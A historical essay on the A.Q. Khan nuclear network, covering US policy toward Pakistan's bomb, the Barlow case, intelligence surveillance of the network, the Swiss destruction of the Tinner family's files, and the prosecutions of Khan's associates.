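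Walters returned in October because the buying had not stopped, and showed Zia drawings of bomb designs that had signs of Chinese influence. Zia gave his word of honour that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear weapon. In November Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan in a memo that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances. The memo's options ranged from cutting off aid to giving another warning. Reagan chose a warning, and at a meeting that December he told Zia not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards or extract plutonium outside them.

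Around the same time, the administration had to decide whether Pakistan's F-16s should carry the most advanced American radar warning equipment. The CIA's deputy director advised against it because Pakistan would probably let China examine the equipment. Other CIA analysts replied that a refusal would cost Washington the influence that had got Walters in to see Zia. Their view won, although it implied that the United States could never use its influence without losing it.

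#### Nazir Vaid

In the summer of 1984, customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to smuggle 50 krytrons out of the country. Krytrons are fast electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. Vaid pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, and his only real punishment was deportation. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in February 1985 that the prosecutors had failed to understand documents linking Vaid to an official of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, and suggested that the government had treated the case leniently.

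*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) presents the State Department's side, which does not look like a simple cover-up. In August 1984, the department's lawyers heard of a possible plea bargain and drafted talking points calling for vigorous prosecution. After Hersh's article, the acting legal adviser said the department had learned of the evidence linking Vaid to Pakistani weapons organisations only after the case was over. But the department's intelligence bureau had asked the collection agencies to tell prosecutors about Vaid's connection to Khan's laboratory, and nobody had checked whether the agencies did so.

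Arch Turrentine of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed the affair and found Hersh's article "generally accurate". He blamed mistakes at the Justice Department and poor communication, but also thought that some people at the State Department might have held back for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan. This is probably right. A cover-up would have required an order, and Burr found no such order. But officials who really cared about the outcome would have made sure that the prosecutors had the evidence. Eight days after the article appeared, the administration told Congress that it planned to supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

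#### The Pressler certifications

The Vaid case annoyed Congress, which in August 1985 passed an amendment by Representative Stephen Solarz to cut aid to countries that broke American export laws in pursuit of a bomb. The president could waive it. The Pressler Amendment, passed the same year, required him to certify annually that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Senator Glenn had wanted him to certify also that Pakistan was not developing a weapon. The White House backed the weaker wording, which let Pakistan keep receiving aid while doing almost everything short of final assembly.

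Reagan had already set a stricter limit in private, telling Zia in a letter of September 1984 that enriching uranium above 5% would have the same significance as breaking the 1982 limits. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, wanted the letter to explicitly threaten to cut off aid, but it did not. Zia's reply did not mention the limit. By June 1986 Adelman was telling the White House that Pakistan had gone well past 5% and could make enough material for one or more bombs. He wrote that Zia "has lied to us again" and would conclude that he could do so with impunity.

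Adelman asked that Pakistan be given a "stark choice" between enrichment and aid, but the State Department prepared only hints for the Pakistani prime minister's visit that July. In its briefing book, the department estimated that Kahuta could produce enough uranium for several bombs a year, but judged that Pakistan did not possess a device. The two findings were compatible, and the law required only the second for aid to continue. Reagan certified that autumn that Pakistan did not possess a device.

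In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez for trying to buy supplies for Kahuta. The Reagan administration said it was too early to conclude that he had official support. A court convicted him later that year, and Reagan certified Pakistan again. The Wilson Center found that some officials had feared an honest answer from Pakistan because it would have made certification impossible.

There was a serious argument for this policy. In September 1985 the CIA predicted that if Washington cut aid, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and work harder on the bomb. Adelman thought Zia might give way to keep the weapons and money, but acknowledged that Zia might resist. Nobody can say who was right, because Washington never seriously threatened to cut aid, but Pakistan did avoid testing a bomb until 1998.

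In October 1990, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before, but Pakistan had also reportedly begun shaping bomb cores by then, so the withdrawal may not have been the only reason for the decision. Still, for most of the 1980s Washington had better intelligence on Pakistan's enrichment than its public statements suggested, and it gave the war in Afghanistan priority.

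#### Richard Barlow

Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who tracked Pakistan's purchases, helped prepare the case against Pervez. At a closed congressional hearing in 1987, after the arrest, he contradicted a more senior intelligence official by saying that Pervez was working for Pakistan's government and that there had been many similar cases. According to the account Barlow later gave Hersh for *On the Nuclear Edge*, a 1993 New Yorker article, colleagues who supported the Afghan war turned against him over his testimony, and he left the agency.

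Barlow moved to the Pentagon in 1989. That summer he objected when officials prepared to tell Congress that Pakistan could not easily adapt its F-16s to carry nuclear weapons. In August the Pentagon gave him notice. It then suspended his security clearances while it investigated him, but later restored them. The Pentagon's inspector general found no reprisal, though investigators elsewhere in government were more sympathetic to him. He spent years seeking compensation from Congress and a federal court. In 2000 the government invoked the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of his case, and he lost.

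The Pentagon maintained that it had acted on Barlow's performance and conduct, and much of the evidence that could test this claim remains secret. But his technical judgments have held up. Pervez was buying for Khan's laboratory, and analysts now generally list the F-16 among the aircraft that could deliver Pakistan's bombs. Barlow's treatment probably also affected other analysts, who could see that a correct answer about Pakistan might end their careers.

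### The sales that nobody was looking for

American officials foresaw early that Pakistan's technology might spread. In July 1979 the CIA speculated that Pakistan might share it with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq, and for a time Washington's main demands were "no test" and "no transfer". Shultz warned Reagan in 1982 about transfers to "unstable Arab countries". At his October meeting with Walters, Zia volunteered that agents of an unnamed country had offered Saudi Arabia a nuclear device for $250 million, and that he had advised King Fahd not to touch it.

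But they expected that any transfer would be made by a government. If Pakistan's president decided to sell, the United States could warn him and threaten to cut Pakistan's aid. Khan's first known sale, to Iran in 1987, went through businessmen in Dubai. That year American officials were arguing about Pervez and the next certification, both of which concerned what Pakistan was buying and building.

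Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), an official British inquiry, found that there were only intermittent clues in the 1990s that Khan was discussing sales. During that decade, the network made its second sale to Iran and began supplying Libya and probably North Korea. Lack of intelligence is therefore the main reason Western governments did not stop the sales that did the most lasting damage. Earlier choices contributed to that lack of intelligence. In the 1980s, the US government had treated Khan's purchasing agents as an embarrassment to manage, and many of the same European suppliers later worked on his exports. After 1990, it also had little aid left that it could threaten to cut.

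### The decision to keep watching, 2000–2003

The intelligence improved quickly around 2000. CIA director George Tenet said in a speech at Georgetown University in February 2004 that American and British agencies had penetrated the network over several years and mapped its front companies, agents, finances and factories. Members of the Tinner family were among the CIA's informants. The Butler Review describes what the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, knew at each stage. The table sets the committee's findings beside what the network was doing.

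| Period | What British intelligence had concluded | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Enrichment equipment was going to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya; the network was expanding to mass-produce parts | Sent Libya two L-2 centrifuges; by Khan's account, sent centrifuges to North Korea |
| 2001 to early 2002 | By March 2002: Khan was running the business through Dubai and had a factory in Malaysia | Sent Libya a machine workshop and the bomb documents; probably also sent UF6 |
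| Mid-2002 | The network was central to Libya's weapons programme; Khan might pass on warhead designs | Continued building the piping in South Africa |
| December 2002 to August 2003 | The danger now outweighed the value of waiting | Sent four shipments of parts from Malaysia |

Butler says the agencies put off action to discover the full extent of the network and learn about its customers' programmes. By early 2003 the British government was alarmed enough to want the network closed down. In his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), Tenet similarly argues that stopping one part too early would have let the rest grow back, and that the aim was to remove the network "root and branch". In September 2003 he met Musharraf in New York and showed him drawings of Pakistani centrifuges that Khan had sold. The BBC China's cargo was seized within weeks.

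Higher priorities may again have delayed action against Khan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States needed Pakistan for another war in Afghanistan, and it had good reason not to humiliate Musharraf by demanding the arrest of a national hero. No public document shows that this caused a delay. The surveillance had begun more than a year before the attacks, so the war was not the original reason for it, though the war may have made waiting more attractive.

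### Whether early arrest would have lost the network

The best evidence for Tenet's argument is that the Libyan order continued after Khan lost his laboratory in March 2001. Arresting Khan that spring would probably have hurt the business more, since he supplied the designs and the customers trusted him. But Tahir and the Europeans would have kept their copies of the drawings and had time to hide. Pakistan would also have had to make the arrest, and Musharraf could easily have refused without detailed proof like the drawings Tenet later showed him, which took years to collect.

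However, three years of watching did not give the agencies the complete picture that was supposed to justify waiting. They apparently missed the Turkish parts on the BBC China and knew little about the South African plant. In March 2005 the Silberman-Robb commission, an American inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, judged that the agencies had been accurate about what equipment Libya had obtained but worse at judging how well Libya could use it. The Turkish and South African cases suggest that they knew less about the supply side than the commission concluded. And if they thought Libya was closer to a working plant than it was, they were waiting despite a risk that looked larger to them than it was.

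Short of arresting Khan, the governments could also have stopped one shipment under the pretext of a routine customs check, or asked Malaysia to inspect the factory on some other ground. Either step might have alerted Tahir and endangered an informant. But the agencies could have tried one of them once they knew the customer, the organiser in Dubai and the factory. By Butler's account they knew all three by July 2002, yet they waited more than a year longer.

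That last year turned out well because Libya gave up the parts it had received, but this owed a good deal to luck. The governments could not have known in 2002 that Gaddafi would offer to disarm. If he had not, they would have left a country that had sponsored terrorism with thousands of centrifuge parts.

The transfer of the bomb documents was the more serious consequence of waiting. They reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002, when the agencies had been following the network for well over a year. The British committee was still warning in July 2002 that Khan might sell such designs, because surveillance had not revealed that he already had. Libya handed over the papers it had received, but nobody could be sure how many other copies the network had made.

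## The bomb designs on the Tinner family's computers

The network had other bomb designs besides Libya's paper drawings. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computers and documents from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who had long supplied Khan. The files included designs for a smaller and more modern weapon. In early 2008, at American urging and during a criminal investigation, the Swiss government shredded and burned what it believed was all of the seized material. That December a prosecutor found a forgotten copy.

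### A family of suppliers

Friedrich Tinner, an engineer, was head of exports at VAT, a vacuum equipment company in eastern Switzerland, when he first dealt with Khan in the mid-1970s. He sold Pakistan custom-made centrifuge parts, most of which also had civilian uses. In March 1979 the American embassy in Bern asked the Swiss government to stop such exports, and Swiss documents on the matter name VAT. Officials had serious doubts about some of the exports but approved them, according to the Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Christoph Blochers Geheimmission in Amerika* (2019), an investigation based partly on interviews with people involved.

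Friedrich had to leave VAT after the Americans told the company's head how close Friedrich was to Khan. In 1982 he founded his own company in the next village and did more business with Pakistan than before. Khan stayed with the Tinners on his visits and invited the couple to his daughter's wedding. Acquaintances thought Friedrich an upright citizen, and for a time he chaired the district branch of the Free Democrats, a pro-business party. It is hard to say how much he knew about Pakistan's bomb in the 1970s, but after losing his job over his ties to Khan, he can't have thought the business was harmless.

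Friedrich Tinner's sons, both mechanics, later joined him. One of them, Urs, supervised the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya. By 2003 the family was also working for the CIA.

On the night of 21 June 2003, a CIA team broke into Marco's house in the village of Jenins while other officers met him at a hotel in Liechtenstein. In two hours the team copied everything on his computers, including the family's correspondence with Khan and plans for nuclear weapons. The CIA then used what it found to press the Tinners to cooperate. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung takes this account from *Fallout* (2011), a book by Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz. Frantz had seen American records while working for the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

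In Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting*, Urs says he told the CIA in 2003 that Libya was about to receive bomb-making equipment. He made this claim after his release from custody, while still under investigation, so he had a reason to present himself as an informant. But the Americans had already told the Swiss government much the same thing in 2006. His cooperation may explain why he reportedly took the hard disk when he left the Malaysian factory in October 2003.

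If the story of the break-in is right, the CIA knew in June 2003 that bomb designs were on a private computer in a Swiss village, and it left them there. Deleting them would have warned Marco and would not have removed copies elsewhere. But the Swiss justice ministry did not learn about the designs for another three years.

In 2004, the IAEA gave the Swiss authorities a list of two companies and 15 people suspected of nuclear dealings with Iran and Libya, according to Stephens and Geiser of Swissinfo. German police arrested Urs Tinner that October and extradited him to Switzerland the next year. The Swiss arrested his father and brother.

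### What the files contained

The seized computer files totaled more than 1,000 megabytes and were hard to read because they were encrypted. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reported that investigators found designs for weapons smaller and more sophisticated than the one in Libya's papers. HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for nuke* dates the discovery to 2006 and adds that the drawings gave essential details of a device compact enough for a type of missile that Iran and more than a dozen developing countries used.

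These files were more worrying than Libya's papers partly because the bomb they described was smaller. None of Libya's missiles could have carried the older Chinese weapon in its papers. The newer design apparently came from Pakistan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?* quotes Albright as saying it would have been ideal for Iran and North Korea, which both had missiles but were struggling to make a warhead small enough to fit them. No public evidence shows that either country received it.

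The electronic format was the other reason. Many of Libya's papers were poor copies, and each new copy would have been a little harder to read, but a computer file does not deteriorate when copied. Its owner can send it abroad in seconds and still have it, and an inspector who finds one copy cannot tell how many others there are. The IAEA noted in its final report on Libya in 2008 that the electronic form made the network's information easier to use and spread. The same design reportedly turned up on the network's computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. At least one IAEA official doubted that the Tinners were the only people who had it.

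In July 2009 an IAEA expert who had examined the surviving weapon papers told a Swiss member of parliament that they did not contain all the knowledge needed to build a bomb. A buyer would also have needed weapon-grade uranium and people able to work with it, so the files would have been most useful to a state that already had both.

Khan denied supplying the design. His denial is hard to believe, because he was the Tinners' link to Pakistan's programme and he admitted keeping drawings of "the device" in a flat in Dubai. It could still be narrowly true if one of his partners copied the drawings without asking.

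Albright asked why the Tinners would have had such designs unless they had sold them for Khan or meant to. But the Tinners may have just kept files they handled for the network, which put its centrifuge drawings on compact discs for Libya and so needed someone to turn paper into files. In that case, they held the designs as technicians or archivists, and someone else may have sold them.

### The American requests

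On 12 July 2006 the US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, told Christoph Blocher, the Swiss justice minister, that the Swiss prosecutors' evidence against the Tinners included plans for nuclear weapons. According to the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, he also said that the family had worked for American and British intelligence. He asked Switzerland to drop the case and hand over all the files. The newspaper says the two men spoke alone, without an interpreter. Blocher told the newspaper that he did not remember such a private talk and always negotiated through an interpreter.

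Blocher also faced a problem with prosecutors, who had learned about the break-in at Jenins and wanted to charge six CIA officers with illegal intelligence work. Under Swiss law, the prosecutors needed permission from the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government.

Blocher proposed destroying the evidence in Switzerland under IAEA supervision. This would rid Switzerland of dangerous papers without giving them to a foreign power, and the case against the Tinners would probably collapse without an order to end it. In late July 2007 he flew to Washington, officially to discuss counter-terrorism and visas. There, subject to his colleagues' approval, he agreed on the plan with Mike McConnell, who coordinated the American intelligence agencies.

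Washington then lobbied the other ministers. On 9 August Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, telephoned the Swiss foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey. Rice said Switzerland had known about the Tinners' trade for years, had ignored American warnings and would damage relations by prosecuting the CIA officers. Calmy-Rey had her officials check the accusation, and they found the record of the embassy's complaint from March 1979. The accusation was true, which probably made the American pressure more effective. Calmy-Rey later said she barely remembered the call and her own department's report had mattered much more to her.

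On 29 August 2007 the Federal Council refused permission to prosecute the CIA officers. It also ruled out charging the Tinners with acting for a foreign state or spying on one. They still faced charges over their exports and over money laundering.

### The order of 14 November 2007

At the end of its regular meeting on 14 November, the Federal Council voted unanimously to destroy everything investigators had seized from the Tinners, including all copies. Blocher had first asked the federal chancellor, the government's chief administrator, to leave the room. The ministers relied on two articles of the constitution that let them protect the country's interests or avert a serious threat to its security without a specific law authorizing them to act.

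Parliament voted Blocher out of the government a few weeks later for unrelated reasons, and his successor, Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, carried out the order. Over three days in late February 2008, vans took 1.9 tonnes of material to a rubbish incinerator on the edge of Bern. It included smashed computers, disks, pipes and valves, and about 30,000 documents, which senior police officials shredded themselves so that as few people as possible would know. The CIA's station chief in Geneva watched. In May the Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, announced the destruction in a statement and took no questions.

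A small parliamentary committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation (oversight delegation), has the right to see any secret government paper, but the government had not told it about the order. When the delegation asked in February 2008, the justice ministry said that files would be destroyed, but did not make clear that all of them would be destroyed that month. The delegation advised keeping the harmless papers for the criminal investigation, but its advice came too late.

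### Whether the government had to destroy everything

*Fall Tinner*, a report the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation completed on 19 January 2009, concluded that destroying all the evidence was disproportionate. Emergency powers require urgency, but the Federal Council had taken 16 months to consider the danger the designs posed to Switzerland. By then there was no specific threat, and officials could have improved security where they kept the papers. The ministers had not asked their own intelligence services to assess the risk. Ordinary evidence was also burned because nobody had separated it from the weapon designs in time.

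The government gave three main reasons for destroying weapon designs, both in 2007 and when it had to decide about the surviving copies:

- **Treaty duty:** the government took the Non-Proliferation Treaty to mean that Switzerland could not keep plans for nuclear weapons.
- **Security:** the ministers told Janiak (2009), in *Recours du Conseil fédéral au droit de nécessité*, that the mere existence of such documents carried a considerable risk. Claude Janiak was the head of the oversight delegation and had put formal questions to them.
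- **Sovereignty:** giving the papers to one of the five recognised nuclear powers would have left Switzerland dependent on that country. The Département fédéral de justice et police's *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a justice ministry press release, also cites the IAEA's view that destruction was the safest way to keep the information out of the wrong hands.

The treaty argument is the weakest of these. The delegation accepted that Switzerland could not keep bomb designs forever but found that it could use them as evidence in a trial. The IAEA took a similar view in June 2009, telling the Swiss that holding such papers was in principle incompatible with their obligations, but that the purpose mattered, and that destroying the papers was safest once they had served that purpose.

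The security argument is better, because defendants and their lawyers normally have a right to see the evidence, and a trial would have exposed the designs to people no nuclear power would have cleared to read them. But it justified locking up or destroying only a small number of pages, and the government burned 1.9 tonnes of material.

The United States had also suggested that a nuclear-weapon state take custody of the designs, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors. The delegation found that the Federal Council never considered this offer. The offer is hard to reconcile with the request Gonzales reportedly made in 2006, since a government that only wanted to stop the trial would hardly have promised prosecutors access. The American position may have softened, different officials may have wanted different things, or the access may have excluded anything about the CIA. If the offer was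 genuine, Switzerland destroyed far more than the United States required.

In Swissinfo's *Cabinet slammed in nuclear secrets case*, Janiak acknowledges that the government acted under American pressure but says it was wrong. The delegation found that the ministers had not named any specific harm to foreign relations that only destruction could prevent. The government replied formally on 17 June 2009 in the Conseil fédéral's *Affaire Tinner* (2009). It maintained that the delegation's own facts showed it had acted lawfully, but agreed to use emergency powers sparingly.

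The delegation's argument is stronger. The government expected that destroying the evidence would probably end the prosecution, which is what Washington had asked for. A government worried mainly about leaks would have started by separating the bomb designs from the rest of the evidence.

### The copy in 39 folders

When the delegation finished its report, it did not know that some of the evidence had survived. A year later, it explained how in Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010). In the spring of 2006, before Gonzales's warning, the federal police finished their report on the Tinners and made a copy for themselves. They offered the prosecutors' office a set too. The office accepted to save itself the copying, but the lead prosecutor never heard about it. For lack of another place, the set went into an archive room, where everyone forgot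 it.

On 16 December 2008 the lead prosecutor found the set in the archive. It contained the police report and 39 folders of attachments, including papers on enrichment and on building nuclear weapons. The archive had electronic entry control and a door alarm, so the set had been fairly safe for two and a half years. But nobody had known it was there, and the government could equally have cited it as proof that officials lose track of dangerous papers.

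On 11 February 2009 the Federal Council decided that the IAEA should pick out and remove the sensitive papers and that prosecutors could have the rest, instead of again ordering everything destroyed. An IAEA expert sorted the folders from 18 to 20 March, marking the enrichment papers and the weapon designs differently. But he said it was not for him to decide what Switzerland could legally keep, and the agency refused to take custody of the papers, as it had hinted it would as early as autumn 2006.

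Andreas Müller, the magistrate investigating the Tinners, learned of the folders on 1 April 2009, at the same time as the public. The official in charge of destroying the files had forbidden prosecutors to tell him. The government said that day he could freely use the harmless papers, but he did not receive the first 24 folders until 7 May.

### The dispute over access

On 24 June the Federal Council decided to destroy the 103 pages of weapon designs and replace each with a sheet describing its contents. Lawyers, judges and the accused could read the enrichment papers and take notes by hand, but not copy them. The Federal Criminal Court objected the same day, saying the descriptions might not be enough for a fair trial.

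Swiss law controlled the export of enrichment documents but did not stop private companies from keeping them in Switzerland. As the delegation pointed out, the government, under its rule on enrichment papers, was denying the magistrate control of documents that any Swiss company could legally have kept.

Müller demanded the files, and the government refused. On 9 July 2009 he went to the federal police headquarters in Bern with a search warrant and seven armed cantonal police officers. Armed federal police met them. The two sides argued for hours over a safe that Müller believed held the keys to the files, and at one point the most senior federal police official sat on it. They agreed to seal the safe and move it to a bank.

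On 3 August officials showed Müller the enrichment papers, which meant the government could get to the files without the safe. Three weeks later the court authorised him to search the remaining papers, but only as far as the government let him see them. The Bundesstrafgericht's *Entscheid vom 24. August 2009* (2009) states that suppressing evidence could obviously affect the outcome of the case, and that the government would have to answer for the consequences.

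The government also withheld Folder 10, which it had not classed as a weapon design and which contained papers on the Tinners' work with the American services. A written correction to the June decision added the folder to the list for destruction, but according to a second correction, the government only meant to keep it out of the case. The court considered the folder relevant because the Tinners justified their conduct by saying they had worked for the CIA. Müller never saw it. A description of a CIA operation would not help anyone build a bomb, so withholding the folder suggests that protecting the Americans was still part of the government's motive.

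The dispute over the bomb designs ended in a compromise. On 27 July the Federal Council postponed destroying them, and it later agreed to wait until the courts had finished. Removing duplicates had meanwhile reduced the 103 pages to 58.

### The plea bargain

Müller recommended charges in December 2010 and sharply criticised the government for obstructing the judiciary. The prosecutors then negotiated a deal with the family, which the Federal Criminal Court approved on 25 September 2012. The court found all three Tinners guilty of promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and Marco also guilty of forging documents.

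Their prison sentences ranged from two years to a little over four. Ackermann, Bühlmann and Hirter (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, report that each man had already spent slightly longer than his sentence in custody, so none of them went back to prison. Friedrich had been free since 2006. A court released Urs in December 2008 and Marco the following month, on bail of 100,000 Swiss francs, according to AFP's *Swiss engineer in global nuclear secrets probe freed on bail* (2009).

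The judges accepted the deal because rejecting it would have meant a full trial, and the loss of so much evidence would probably have led to acquittals or an end to the case. The fire therefore gave the Tinners a strong bargaining position. It could also have hurt them, since evidence about their help to the CIA might have supported a lighter sentence. The forgotten folders probably helped the prosecutors get a conviction, because they restored some of what the government had burned.

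### What destruction could achieve

The government had thought in 2008 that it had finished destroying the Tinner documents. In March 2013, after the judgments had become final, the justice ministry destroyed the 58 pages and most of the enrichment papers in the presence of IAEA representatives, and gave the agency the few enrichment papers it had requested. The ministry announced in *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (Département fédéral de justice et police, 2013) that Switzerland no longer had any Tinner documents due for destruction.

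The table lists the copies of the Tinners' files, or of the weapon design itself, that have come to light.

| Where | How the copy got there | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The Tinners' computers | Through the network | Officials destroyed them in February 2008 |
| The CIA | Officers copied Marco's computers in June 2003 | Unknown; the agency presumably kept it |
| Prosecutors' archive in Bern | Police made a spare set in 2006 | Officials destroyed the weapon designs in 2013 |
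| Swiss federal courts | Lawyers and officials sent case papers there for appeals | The 2007 order missed them; they may not have included weapon designs |
| Bangkok and other cities | Reportedly through the network's own computers | Unknown |

In April 2009 the court wrote to the justice ministry asking whether the court's copies of the papers needed special protection. It got no reply, and the ministry later said the letter had never arrived.

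Destroying the Swiss files could prevent a leak from Switzerland but could not make the design secret again, because the network had held it for years and anyone with a copy could have sold it before the Swiss seized the files. Police were guarding the Swiss copies, so those were among the least likely to leak. The remaining danger came from people and computers beyond the reach of the Swiss authorities.

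Destroying the weapon designs still had some value. Each copy could be stolen or mishandled by a careless official, and Switzerland had no use for them after the trial. The delegation never argued for keeping them permanently. The government destroyed the designs in 2013, once the judgments were final, which was close to what the delegation had recommended. Nothing suggests that the four-year wait caused a leak.

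The Swiss government's burning of the material in 2008 was harder to justify because its copy of the design was already under guard and the burning also destroyed evidence about other copies. The Tinners' computers, disks and e-mails offered one of the best chances of tracing the design's spread, since they might have shown when the designs arrived, who sent them and whether anyone passed them on. Swiss investigators and IAEA experts had examined part of this material, and the CIA had its own copy of Marco's files from 2003. But anyone who later found the design on another computer could no longer compare it with the Swiss originals.

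## Who was prosecuted and what punishment they received

The Tinners walked free in 2012 because Urs and Marco had already served their time in custody and their father's two-year sentence was suspended, Deutsche Welle reported. Few of Khan's other associates were held for as long as the brothers. Breivik and Toft (2007), researchers at Norway's defence research institute, counted about 15 people in eight countries who had faced charges by early 2007. By September 2011, nobody associated with the network was still in prison, according to Time (2011). Khan never served a prison sentence.

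### Khan

The Dutch never tried Khan for taking centrifuge designs. In 1983 a court sentenced him in absentia to four years for two letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts, according to Stop Wapenhandel. Charging him over the letters made sense, because prosecutors could show them to a judge but could not prove what he had carried out of FDO. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the summons had been misaddressed. Khan presented this as proof of his innocence, though the court had not ruled on the charge itself.

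The Dutch government then gave up on prosecuting Khan, mainly because it could not reach him in Pakistan. But Slijper reports that on 24 December 1988 Khan was caught in a car at the Belgian border, travelling with Henk Slebos under a false name, and deported to Pakistan. The Dutch could have handed him a new summons then if they had still wanted to try him.

Pakistan did not charge Khan. It detained him after Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, warned Musharraf by telephone that Washington would soon make the affair public. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. He reportedly also signed a 12-page confession, which Pakistan has never published. Investigators questioned between 11 and 25 KRL employees, none of whom stood trial, according to Breivik and Toft. Pakistan could have used its existing Official Secrets Act, but a trial would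 have let Khan name the generals who he said had approved the sales.

Khan spent five years under house arrest, with looser conditions from 2007. In 2008 he took back his confession and said Musharraf had made him a scapegoat. On 6 February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared him a free citizen, under secret terms he had agreed with the government, but guards still restricted his movements. Six days later, according to the Arms Control Association, the Republican congressman Ed Royce proposed that American aid to Pakistan should depend partly on its record on proliferation. In an aid law passed that autumn, Congress asked Pakistan for "relevant information from or direct access to" people in such networks. Pakistan could satisfy the law by providing information without producing Khan, and neither American nor IAEA investigators ever questioned him in person. He died on 10 October 2021,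 aged 85, and received a state funeral.

### Slebos and the Dutch courts

Slebos, Khan's friend from university, was in legal trouble on and off for 25 years. In 1983 Dutch customs caught him sending an American oscilloscope, an instrument for measuring fast electrical signals, to Pakistan without a licence. He told the court that he had regularly supplied Khan's enrichment project since 1977, and the judges sentenced him to a year in prison. In 1986 an appeal court reduced this to a suspended six-month sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders, because he had no criminal record and prosecutors had not proved that the oscilloscope was for the nuclear programme. The fine was less than a twentieth of the profit his letterbox company, OPAK, made in 1981.

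Slijper writes that in early 1982, Dutch ministries learned that Slebos was trying to order steel half-spheres, apparently for a bomb. They considered withdrawing his passport, decided that a prosecution was unlikely to succeed, and warned manufacturers instead. That summer a Dutch trader named Van Belle became suspicious of an order from Slebos for several hundred kilos of depleted uranium and reported it to the Israeli embassy in Brussels. Officials stopped the cargo and arrested Van Belle. He was the only person tried over it, which probably did not encourage other suppliers to report suspicious orders.

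The next case began in 2001, and only because Germany and the United States asked for it, according to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005). Prosecutors charged Slebos over five exports to a Pakistani institute that bought for KRL: pressure gauges, rubber seals, bearings, graphite and a controlled chemical. In December 2005 a court in Alkmaar sentenced him to 12 months, eight of them suspended. He appealed, and on 30 January 2009 the Amsterdam appeal court increased his sentence to 18 months, six of them suspended, and imposed fines of €135,000, according to *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export* (Stop Wapenhandel, 2009).

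The judgment against a former employee of Slebos, Rechtbank Alkmaar (2005), describes one such case in detail. In August 2001 the economics ministry used the catch-all rule to block a shipment of seals. The seals came back to the office, and according to the employee, Slebos said they could be thrown away. The employee drove them to Belgrade, where his brother was to send them on to Pakistan. He argued that the seals no longer belonged to anyone and that the ministry's order did not apply to him as a private person. The judges did not believe him, partly because investigators found a list on which he had written "delivered" and "Belgrado" next to the order for the seals.

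The court found that the export of the bearings was legal. The ministry's catch-all order had never taken effect because it was sent to the wrong address, and not by registered post. The court also found that two Dutch intelligence officers had attended searches without the examining magistrate's permission, and that one of them had gone through files himself. This did not help the employee, because the premises were not his. The court gave him 180 hours of community work, a suspended three-month sentence and a €5,000 fine.

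### Lerch, Wisser and Geiges

The piping for Libya's cascades led to trials in two countries. South African police had the equipment. Six days after his arrest, Johan Meyer, whose factory had built it, agreed to testify in return for his freedom. Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, the engineers who had brought him the work, said the equipment was for water purification.

Disproving that took three years, with help from the IAEA. The plea agreement included statements from an American energy official and two experts from US nuclear laboratories, according to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *AQ KHAN TRIAL* (2007). Wisser pleaded guilty in September 2007 to seven counts, three concerning Libya and four concerning Pakistan, including forging order forms to obtain German vacuum equipment. The South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction lists suspended prison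 terms totaling 18 years, plus three years of correctional supervision, which meant house arrest. He also forfeited €2.8 million and 6 million rand. Oneindia (2007) quotes his lawyer telling reporters, "I'm very pleased because he's not going to jail."

Geiges, who was gravely ill with cancer, pleaded guilty in February 2008 and received a 13-year suspended sentence. His plea ended a trial that might have lasted three years. Prosecutors had tried to hold the trial in secret, but the Mail & Guardian defeated them in court. The newspaper's *Nuclear traffic web stays secret* (2008) reported that the plea agreement left out all classified material. Wisser's agreement had mentioned supplying a country other than Pakistan, but Geiges's did not. The newspaper's sources said the country was Iran, a South African ally. Libya is at least as likely, since three of Wisser's counts concerned it.

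Gotthard Lerch, Wisser's German partner, was harder to convict. Switzerland arrested him in 2004 and extradited him to Germany. His first trial, in Mannheim in 2006, collapsed after the court found that the government had withheld documents, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. At his second trial, in Stuttgart, he made a deal and confessed in October 2008 to helping design and produce the piping. The court sentenced him on October 16 to five and a half years. He was unlikely to go back to prison, according to an American consulate cable in Scoop's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008), because he had already spent 22 months in custody, the judge took off a year for delays in the case, and the rest became probation. He also had to pay €3.5 million, roughly what he had earned from the job.

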